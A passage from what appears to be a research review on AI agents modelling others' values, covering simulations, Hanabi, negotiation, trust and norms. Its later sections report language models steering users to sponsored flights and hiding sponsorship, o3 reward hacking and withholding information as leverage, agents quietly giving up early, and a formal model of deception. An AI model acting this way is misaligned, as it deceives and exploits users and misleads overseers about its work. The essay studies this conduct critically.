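| Flexibility (departure from own goal, from 0 to 1) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The privacy result follows almost directly from the rule for deleting facts. About half of all meetings are between agents of the same type. If a justification contains two private facts, the risk and the preference, the agent drops one of them in those meetings and neither in the others, so it withholds about 25 per cent of private facts overall. A more informative result is that agents who said less were believed slightly more often. However, the paper prints identical effect sizes for acceptance and social experience, and they fit only social experience, so the two-point rise in acceptance is probably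 a weaker result than it appears in the paper. Exanna and the society that shares everything did not differ in flexibility to a statistically significant degree.

The improvement came partly from freedom-loving agents giving up some of their own payoff as actors, which fell from 0.96 to 0.94. They departed from their own goals more often than in the other societies (0.09 against 0.06). The gains went to observers. The payoff of health-minded observers rose from -0.05 in the society that shares everything to 0.02, and that of freedom-loving observers rose from -0.38 to -0.28.

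Tzeng and colleagues repeated the simulation with less extreme agents, who gave their main value a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Exanna's agents again had the best social experience, at 0.65 against 0.53 and 0.52 in the other two societies. They also had 63 per cent of their justifications accepted, against 61 and 60 per cent. With only five runs, however, this lead over the society that shares everything could be due to chance.

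Exanna's agents can see each other's type, so they never have to infer anyone's values. The agents in the comparison societies can also see types, and they learned rules such as wearing a mask in the office around a health-minded colleague. The experiment therefore compares three ways of justifying an action among agents who all know each other's values. Because every society has that knowledge, the experiment cannot show whether it improves interaction.

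### Turning a model of other players on and off

Montes tested TomAbd, an agent that adopts another player's viewpoint to explain that player's move, in Hanabi. At each team size, teams played the same 500 deals twice, once with this ability switched on and once with it switched off.

| Players | Score without | Score with | Average increase | Points per hint without | Points per hint with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
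| 2 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 27% | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 18.0 | 45% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11.2 | 16.5 | 49% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 14.4 | 59% | 0.33 | 0.62 |

Two hints, one for colour and one for number, identify a card completely, so half a point per hint is a natural benchmark. Teams that interpreted each other's hints beat this benchmark in more than three-quarters of their games, while teams that did not interpret them fell short of it in about the same share of theirs.

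These gains are large, but the setting makes them easy to get. Every team consists of copies of one agent, so each player's model of how the others choose is exactly right. The players also follow human conventions for giving hints that convey more than their literal content. With TomAbd switched off, they still send these hints, but no player infers the extra meaning, so a team with plainer conventions might have lost fewer points. Other programs have averaged up to 24.6 points out of 25, so agents can also play well without explicitly modelling their teammates.

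Hanabi also provides little evidence about modelling values, because all the players want the same thing. They have to infer what the others believe and know about the cards. A model of values would matter in a game where two players with the same information might want different moves.

### How many orders of theory of mind are worth having

Competitive games show what each further order of theory of mind adds. Suppose that Alice has often played rock in rock-paper-scissors:

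- A zero-order Bob, who learns only from her past moves, expects rock and plays paper.
- A first-order Alice puts herself in his place, predicts paper and plays scissors.
- A second-order Bob predicts this and plays rock.
- A third-order Alice predicts that and plays paper.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, had such agents compete in this game, in two versions with five moves instead of three, and in a bidding game that requires planning over five rounds. In all four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind. Third-order theory of mind added much less. One player's gain is always the other's loss in these games, so the results show an advantage over an opponent but no improvement in the interaction as a whole.

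Negotiation can benefit both sides. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, de Weerd and colleagues (2022) used Colored Trails, a game in which players cross a board of coloured tiles and pay for each step with a chip of the same colour. Two proposers each offer to swap chips with a responder, who accepts the better offer or neither. All three players can see each other's chips and destinations. A zero-order proposer treats the destinations as features of the board and records which offers the responder accepted. A first-order proposer works out what the others would do if they wanted to reach those destinations.

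The proposers played 1,000 games to gain experience, and the researchers then measured their gains in the next game, averaged over 5,000 repetitions. When nothing changed between games, a zero-order proposer facing another zero-order agent gained 14.8 points from trading, and a first-order proposer gained 16.8. When the destinations changed each time, the zero-order proposer had only about 83 relevant games to learn from, so it gained little. When the board and chips changed too, it gained nothing, while a first-order proposer gained 22.0 points. There are about 300 million billion possible boards, so the zero-order proposer almost never saw one twice, and it kept asking for all the responder's chips in return for none.

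This result fits the scheduling example, where past replies gave no guidance about the new calendar option but the responder's values did. The 22-point gap probably overstates the advantage of modelling others' values, though, because the zero-order proposer learns about each board separately. A better program could generalise from similar boards without representing anyone's goals.

On an unchanging board, replacing two zero-order proposers with two second-order proposers raised the total gain from 51.4 to 56.9 points, but the responder got all of the benefit. The responder's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 points, while each proposer's fell from 15.0 to 14.4. Second-order proposers raised their offers only when they believed that their competitor might also make a good one.

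Even on an unchanging board, third-order proposers did better than second-order ones if the competitor also used theory of mind. Fourth-order theory of mind gave no further advantage there. De Weerd and colleagues conclude that theory of mind, including its higher orders, becomes more useful as the environment becomes less predictable.

Which order of theory of mind helps also depends on what the agents know about each other. *Negotiating with Other Minds* (2017), by the same researchers, studied negotiations in which agents lack full information about each other. First-order theory of mind helped little, but second-order agents did much better because they could consider what their own offers would reveal about their interests. People who negotiated with a second-order program also began to use second-order reasoning without being told to.

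Deeper reasoning about another agent can also hinder cooperation. In *Higher-order Theory of Mind in the Tacit Communication Game* (2015), a sender has to tell a receiver their shared goal without an agreed language. First-order and second-order agents could set up communication faster, but the benefit depended on an agent's role, and some pairs cooperated better when they reasoned at lower orders.

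### Preferences in negotiation

Li and colleagues tested language-model negotiators that had to infer each other's priorities from the conversation. To see whether more accurate estimates went with better deals, they split the negotiations at the median accuracy.

| Outcome | Less accurate half | More accurate half |
|---|---|---|
| Joint points missed | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Best outcome on the issue where both sides agreed | 18.8% | 26.7% |

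Understanding the other side should matter most in the second row, but with 154 deals, a difference of eight percentage points could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also measured accuracy after the negotiation, so a clear conversation could have produced both the good estimate and the good deal. Dishonesty does not explain the poor results, since agents permitted to misrepresent their priorities missed 21.6 per cent of the joint points and honest ones missed 19.5 per cent, a difference that could also be chance.

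The training results in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* are better evidence that modelling the other side helps, though they support predicting its moves more than knowing its preferences.

Software that negotiates with people faces a different problem, because people do not play as game theory prescribes. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) compares several agents that played Colored Trails with people. In one version, the players first decide what to reveal and then bargain. An agent that played an equilibrium strategy, which assumes rational opponents, had no significant advantage over people in either role. SIGAL, which combined decision theory with machine learning, had a significant advantage in both roles. So did PAL, another learning agent, in a version where players could break their agreements. Learning about people seems to have helped, but an agent can learn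 how people respond to offers without learning what they value.

### How much a person cares about others' gains

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to others' gains compared with their own. It is narrower than a value system. As Tzeng and colleagues explain the difference, values define what matters to an agent, while social value orientation describes how important its own gain is to it in relation to others' gains. In its simplest form, a person with orientation *w* judges an option by

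*U = own gain + w × other's gain*

Driving shows why this one number, *w*, could be useful. Suppose a driver lets another car merge, which costs her 2 seconds and saves the other car 6. If she considers only time, 6*w* must be more than 2, so *w* is above 0.33. Later she refuses to give way when it would cost her 4 seconds and save the other car 6, so *w* is below 0.67. A car that has seen both choices can predict that she will give way in a case it hasn't seen, where it costs her 3 seconds and saves the other car 12, because this requires only a *w* above 0.25.

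The prediction fails if she gave way for another reason. She may have feared a scratch on her car, and on a wider road she may not give way at all. A merging car that relied on her supposed generosity would then be in danger, so it would need to check her speed as well as its estimate of her values.

Stanley and colleagues' altruism weight closely resembles social value orientation, and their simulated observers estimated it well from 24 choices. But those observers only made predictions and had no decisions of their own to make, so a separate test is needed to find out whether an accurate estimate of someone's orientation leads to smoother merging or better bargains.

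### Choosing whom to trust with a task

An agent that delegates a task can use values to decide whom to ask. Most computational models of trust rely on how reliable the other agent has been, which gives no guidance about a stranger or a new kind of task. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems*, add a second component based on shared values. If *V_A* and *V_B* are the sets of values that agents *A* and *B* consider relevant to the task, then

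*trust of A in B = number of values in both sets − number of A's values that conflict with B's*

An agent that shares two of *A*'s values and conflicts with one scores 1. *A* asks whichever candidate has the highest score.

The choice becomes harder when the chosen agent needs help. Suppose a customer wants a red chair and cares about durability, safety, beauty and low cost. The carpenter cares about durability and safety and has to hire a painter. One painter cares about safety, the other about beauty and low cost, and nobody's values conflict. A "cautious" carpenter counts only the values that all three people share and so chooses the first painter, by 1 to 0. A "bold" carpenter counts every value that a painter shares with either the customer or the carpenter and so chooses the second, by 2 to 1. The customer would probably prefer the second painter too.

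Chhogyal and colleagues worry that a bold carpenter may hire a painter who shares mostly the carpenter's values, and that the customer's values then get lost further down the chain. They suggest counting the values the painter shares with the customer and with the carpenter, and subtracting the difference from the painter's score. In this example, the correction has the opposite effect. The second painter, who shares two values with the customer and none with the carpenter, loses 2 points, while the first loses none. The carpenter then hires the first painter, who suits the customer less well. Applying the correction only when the match favoured the carpenter would avoid this.

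The score ignores how important each value is, so agreement about the colour scheme could cancel out a conflict about safety. It also doesn't measure skill, so a painter who shares all of the customer's values could still paint badly. Chhogyal and colleagues include reliability in their full formula, but they leave it at zero when there is no history. The model also assumes that everyone's values are public. If candidates report their own values, they have a reason to claim the same values as the customer. Chhogyal and colleagues present no experiment, so it remains unknown whether agents who choose partners this way get better work.

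### What a model costs, and what a wrong one costs

In Hanabi, Montes found that agents took hundreds of milliseconds to interpret a move. They took longer in larger teams, where each agent has more facts to search through. An agent sees 10 facts about other players' cards in a two-player game and 32 in a five-player game. The delay is harmless in a card game but could matter for a car about to merge.

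*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* examines the problem mathematically and suggests that the order of reasoning, or how deeply an agent nests its reasoning about other minds, may not be what makes it intractable. An agent limited to first-order theory of mind might therefore still be too slow if it has too many possible situations to consider.

A wrong model of another agent's values can do more harm than no model. Suppose a freedom-loving agent in Exanna's simulation goes without a mask and mistakes a health-minded relative for someone who cares about freedom. It leaves out the infection risk, the fact most likely to persuade the relative. Acceptance by a family member adds 1 point in the simulation and rejection subtracts 1, so the omission can lower the agent's score by 2 points, compared with only 0.5 for a stranger. An agent that is unsure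 of the observer's values can give both reasons, but it gives up some privacy by doing so.

Agents' models of others' values are also often wrong. Li and colleagues asked their model to estimate the lowest score the other side would accept in a deal. The true figure was 30 per cent of the other side's maximum, and the estimates were off by 22.9 points out of 100 on average. An agent that relied on such an estimate would often make offers the other side would reject, or give away far more than it needed to. Its user might never notice, since nearly all the negotiations ended in agreement.

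In an organisation, such errors can spread from one agent to the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists mistaken assumptions about other agents' knowledge, goals or behaviour among six main ways in which groups of language-model agents fail. It describes companies where one agent handles new employees, another sets up their computer access and a third arranges their pay. Even though the same company owns all three, the first may wrongly assume that the second puts speed before security, and so promise a new employee access on a day when the second is still running checks.

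### An experiment that would separate values from actions

None of these studies shows that modelling another agent's values works better than modelling its actions alone. De Weerd and colleagues' study with changing boards comes closest, but the goals were visible and the agent that learned from actions could not generalise.

A fairer test could use two scheduling proposers with the same values, the same training data and the same method of choosing an offer from their predictions. The first would learn to predict directly from an offer's description whether a responder will accept it. The second would estimate how much the responder cares about speed and privacy, and predict the reply from that estimate. The first proposer must not receive offers already scored on speed and privacy, because by learning how much each score raises the chance of acceptance, it would in effect learn the value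 weights.

After training, the researchers would change how an offer affects the values, but not the responder's weights. For example, the calendar software could start removing names from every full calendar, and both proposers could read about the change. The privacy-minded responder would then accept a full calendar. A proposer that understands why the responder used to refuse should offer one, while a proposer that has only learned that the responder refuses full calendars will keep offering free slots. If the proposer without a separate model of values also predicts that the responder will accept, such a model adds nothing in this setting.

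The researchers should also give some proposers the responder's true weights and others the weights of a different responder. If proposers with the wrong weights make equally good offers, they are not using the weights. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test for language models, varying how much an agent learns about the other side's payoffs before bargaining begins. This would show whether a better model of the other side causes better deals, which their comparison of accurate and inaccurate negotiators could not show.

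The same test with familiar offers would probably show a much smaller difference. On an unchanging board, modelling the others' goals earned a proposer only 2 points more than relying on experience alone. A scheduling agent that deals with the same few requests every week may not benefit enough from estimating anyone's values to justify the effort.

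## Whether understanding another agent's values leads to respecting them

An agent that models its partner well may bargain better, but the partner does not always share in the gain. In the scheduling example, the proposer could use the responder's weights to find an offer that left the responder with almost nothing. The other side's values can enter such a decision at two points:

*value of an offer = P(the other accepts) × (own score + w × the other's score)*

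A better model of the other agent improves the estimates of *P* and of the other's score, but it does not change *w*, the weight the agent gives to the other's interests. An agent respects another's values when it gives them weight for their own sake, even when it could ignore them without any loss to itself.

### One model of a person, several uses

A travel assistant might know that a client hates to miss her children's bedtime. Two flights would get her home in time, and one of them lands half an hour earlier but costs twice as much. A helpful assistant tells her that both will do and recommends the cheaper one. If the more expensive airline pays a commission, the assistant could recommend that flight instead, either by truthfully stressing the extra half-hour or by falsely hinting that the cheaper flight often runs late. All three approaches rely on the same correct belief about the client.

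*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges that knowing a person's preferences would let a model choose the arguments and emotional appeals most likely to work on them. Shoppers can scroll past or block an ordinary online advertisement, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out, but a chat can combine advice and advertising in the same sentence.

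Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as assistants for a booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. Each model chose whether to recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 100 times for each type of user and level of reasoning. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 28 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus.

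The models took users' apparent wealth into account, recommending the more expensive, sponsored flight on average to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. But this was not always out of concern for the user. When a user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the average rate was 21.4 per cent, which Wu and colleagues link to the models' inference that such a user would probably not buy the sponsored one. When the user could afford neither ticket, the rate rose to 31.5 per cent, although the sponsored flight would have put the user further into debt.

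In another version, the user asked for a particular flight from a non-sponsoring airline. The models said nothing false about either flight, but when they mentioned a sponsored alternative, they concealed the sponsorship 65 per cent of the time on average.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats the flight test with ten open models and two from OpenAI, and adds short requests a user could make. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open models and to zero in the other two. The models could therefore serve the user, and mostly did when the user asked in the right way. An instruction from the company was less reliable. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 per cent of the time.

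### Experiments on knowing and acting

An agent may fail to act on someone's values because it lacks skill rather than concern. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3.1-8B recognised people's mental states 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9 per cent of the time. All 14 models in *DialToM* (2026) also did better at identifying mental states in a conversation than at using them to forecast how it would continue. An experiment has to rule out this explanation to show a lack of respect.

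Few experiments directly test whether a model that understands another party's values will respect them. Wu and colleagues, for instance, never asked their models what the user valued. A direct test would have a model state another party's values, check the answer, and then give the model a reason to ignore them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, comes closest. METR asked OpenAI's o3 ten times whether a plan o3 had produced for cheating on a programming task fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. This result covers one older model and concerns the purpose of a task, which is narrower than a value.

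*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separates skill from willingness more carefully. Ten copies of a model play a 20-round game in which they are instructed to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue. Each agent works on two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. Agents ask each other for the pieces they need, so nobody has to guess what the others need. Sending a piece is free and the sender keeps its own copy, but only the agent that completes a task earns money from it, so sending information neither helps nor hurts the sender.

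Yadav and colleagues also ran two altered versions. With automatic requests, software asks for every missing piece and the models decide whether to send it, which tests their willingness to share. With automatic answers, software sends every piece that a model asks for, which tests the models' skill. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of perfect play.

| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
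|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

o3 played almost perfectly when software did the sending, so a lack of skill cannot explain most of its poor results in the normal game. Its private reasoning points to the cause. In 39.3 per cent of the notes it wrote before acting, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

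The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in the normal game, but completed only a third as many tasks when software made the requests. It may have reacted to the number or form of the automatic requests. If so, the middle column measures more than willingness.

An agent's own values can also affect how hard it works for someone else. *Value Leakage* (2026) counted how many times models tried to send money to a named recipient, as instructed, through a tool that always returned an error. The models tended to make more attempts when they had rated a donation to that recipient more highly, even though the user's wish was equally clear each time. A user who saw only the final failure would not know that the agent had given up early.

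### Understanding as a means of deception

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) defines deception as the intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. On this account, an agent cannot deceive without a model of its target's mind. If it misleads someone without having worked out what they would conclude, it has not deceived them.

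Before speaking, the deceptive agent adds a possible answer to the beliefs it attributes to its target and works out what the target would infer. If the inference is the one the agent wants, it gives that answer. The procedure itself is neutral, because an honest agent could run the same simulation to avoid leaving a false impression.

The deceiver estimates its chance of success by multiplying two probabilities, which represent how much the target trusts it and how confident it is in its model of the target. A "cautious" deceiver stays honest unless the product is at least 0.75, so understanding the target better can make it less honest. With trust at 0.9 and confidence at 0.8, the product is 0.72, and the agent tells the truth. If it gets to know the target better and its confidence rises to 0.9, the product is 0.81, and it attempts the deception.

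How agents treat each other may also affect how well they understand each other. *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* uses a simulated evolutionary game to argue that deception drives the emergence of higher-order theory of mind. An agent's skill at understanding others is therefore not evidence of goodwill towards them.

### Making the other's welfare one of the agent's own values

One remedy is for an agent to value other agents' welfare. *A Logic of Evaluation* (Lorini, 2021) shows formally how this changes the agent's choices. In the logic, *Vᵢφ* means that agent *i* values *φ* being true. One situation is at least as good as another for an agent if it satisfies all the agent's values that the other does.

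In Lorini's example, an obstacle blocks two robots' charging station. Each robot values keeping its battery charged and not exploiting the other. A robot exploits the other by leaving it to clear the obstacle alone.

| Who clears the obstacle | Robot 1 can charge | Robot 1 avoids exploiting robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots | Yes | Yes |
| Only robot 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Only robot 2 | Yes | No |
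| Neither | No | Yes |

Each robot can satisfy both of its values only by helping, so both help. If each knows the other's values and situation, it can also predict that the other will help. Without its concern about exploitation, robot 1 would be just as satisfied to let robot 2 do all the work. (A formula in the paper assigns both concerns about exploitation to robot 1, but the result requires one for each robot.)

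The logic cannot settle the choice when respecting another agent conflicts with one of the robot's other values. If robot 1's arm breaks, it has to choose between the last two rows, letting robot 2 do the work or letting its own battery run down. Each row satisfies one value that the other does not, so neither ranks higher. A robot that cared only about its battery would prefer to exploit robot 2. Adding the second value removes that preference without creating the opposite one. To prefer sparing robot 2, the robot needs weights on its values, which Lorini leaves to later work, and the designer has to decide how much battery life to give up for another robot's welfare.

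Researchers have also tried to train concern for others into language models. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes models towards a chosen utility function. One version of the function, named after the philosopher Immanuel Kant, takes into account what would happen if everyone acted as the agent does. The agent can therefore consider others without a model of what any particular person values.

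### What people want and what they would want if informed

A more radical approach, which de Font-Reaulx assumes, is to make the values an agent has learned from a person its only objective. The agent then has no interests of its own that could conflict with the person's. However, any mistake in its model of the person's values becomes a mistake in its objective, and even a correct model can include wants that rest on the person's own mistakes.

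De Font-Reaulx's smoker wrongly thinks that smoking is almost harmless, so what the smoker wants can differ greatly from what the smoker would want if informed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the smoker values smoking for its own sake at 4 and a serious illness at −50. The smoker thinks that smoking raises the chance of illness by 0.01, so smoking seems to be worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. If it really raises the chance by 0.2, it is worth 4 − 10 = −6 by the smoker's own values.

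An agent that serves the actual want buys the cigarettes and helps cause an outcome the smoker would hate. An agent that serves the informed want refuses, overriding an adult's request based on its own estimates of the facts and of how the smoker would respond to them. Either estimate could be wrong, and the smoker may get no chance to correct it.

The agent can often avoid this choice by telling the smoker about the risk. If the smoker believes it, the actual want and the informed want become the same. The smoker may still want to smoke. Someone who valued smoking at 12 would still rate it at +2 with full knowledge, and an agent that refused to help this person would be imposing different values.

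If the smoker hears the evidence and rejects it, the agent still has to choose whether to defer. When the risk falls mainly on the person who takes it, there is a good case for informing them and then deferring, because they can correct the agent but may be unable to undo its refusal. This works less well in an emergency. If someone is about to drink bleach thinking it is water, the agent should take the glass away first and explain afterwards, because the person wants water.

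Informing people can also turn into manipulation. The first smoker will quit if they believe the added risk is above 0.08. An agent that cared only about getting them to quit could claim a risk of 0.5, which would work as well as the truth. Such an agent might even find it easier to change people's values than to satisfy them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* uses the term "preference laundering" for a system gradually shifting its users' preferences towards its own aims while appearing to serve them. An agent that pursues the values it has learned from people therefore also needs limits on how it may influence them. People's dislike of manipulation could provide some of these limits, but only if the agent has learned about that dislike too.

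### Why people's values cannot simply be added

An agent that serves several people has to combine their values. The simplest method is to add up everyone's scores for each option and choose the option with the highest total, but the total can be meaningless if people understand the same value differently. In an example from Lorini, Ann and Bob both condemn unfair acts, but Ann considers an act fair if it aims at the greatest total benefit, while Bob considers it fair if it does the most for the person who is worst off. Suppose one plan gives three residents benefits of 10, 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 each. Ann thinks the first plan is fair because its total is 20 instead of 15. Bob thinks the second plan is fair because nobody gets less than 5. An agent that recorded only that both care strongly about fairness would conclude that they fully agree, but would not know which plan to choose.

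Adding scores also requires a common scale. If Ann scores the two plans 1 and 0, and Bob scores them 0 and 1, the plans tie. If Bob instead scores them 0 and 3, his plan wins, even though he would still make the same choice between them. The two fishers' scores for equality had a similar problem. The agent could rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, but then a resident who slightly prefers one plan would have as much influence as a neighbour who stands to lose a home.

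Some values may have no common scale. Tzeng and Dignum consider a social media platform where one user finds a sarcastic meme funny and another finds it offensive. The platform has to set freedom of expression against protection from harm. Someone must also decide whose values count before the platform can combine them, and Tzeng and Dignum ask who should have that authority.

People could bargain instead, but the outcome then depends on what each can do without an agreement, even if their values stay the same. Suppose two neighbours are dividing 100 hours in a workshop, and each wants as many hours as possible. If neither can use it until they agree, dividing the gains from agreement equally gives them 50 hours each. If one holds the key and can take 40 hours regardless, agreeing gains them only 60 hours, and dividing those equally leaves her with 70 hours and her neighbour with 30.

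### Binding agents by norms

A norm can protect people even from an agent that gives their values no weight, as long as someone notices and can punish violations. But a negotiated norm reflects the power of those who negotiated it, and it may not cover situations nobody foresaw.

Yadav and colleagues provide some evidence on rules and incentives, although they imposed these on the agents instead of letting them negotiate. One group of models received an explicit rule to ask for what they need, send what others ask for and submit finished tasks at once. Another received a small payment for each piece of information they sent, worth a tenth of a completed task. The rule raised o3 from 17 to 31 per cent of perfect play, and the payment raised it to 49 per cent. GPT-5-mini improved more with the rule, which raised it from 39 to 77 per cent, than with the payment, which raised it to 67 per cent.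 These gains do not show that the models cared more about the others, and a model that shares information for a payment may stop sharing when the payments end.

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose continually adjusting a community's norms and its members' values to each other. Each member is a person or organisation with a software agent that represents its values. The community is in value-norm equilibrium when its norms and its members' values are aligned, so that members can follow the norms without acting against their values.

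Ajmeri and colleagues describe two ways to move towards this balance. In norm revision, the organisation changes its rules, for example by dropping a vaccination requirement after a pandemic ends. In value reflection, members reconsider their priorities or recognise ones they had overlooked. If a software agent repeatedly fails to find an action that satisfies both the norms and its user's values, it could start this process and ask the user which matters more.

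They do not want perfect obedience. Members may break a norm if they can justify it, and low-risk violations can show the organisation that a norm needs to change. High compliance is ambiguous evidence, because people may comply out of conviction or fear. People lose trust in norms that change too slowly and struggle to coordinate when norms change too quickly.

A community can reach equilibrium without respecting everyone in it, because it can get there by persuading members to give up their values. Ajmeri and colleagues want value reflection to preserve autonomy and pluralism, but an agent that prompts its user to reflect could influence the user's answer. Averaging across a group can also miss harm to a minority. In one of their examples, a lung patient works with people who don't wear masks. If the patient has nine colleagues who all dislike masks, a norm that leaves masks optional suits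 nine people out of ten, and a simple average would put the group close to equilibrium while the patient's health was at risk. Ajmeri and colleagues call for measures that account for minority values but do not say how much a minority's loss should count. Their proposal is a research agenda that they have not yet tested in a simulation or with people.
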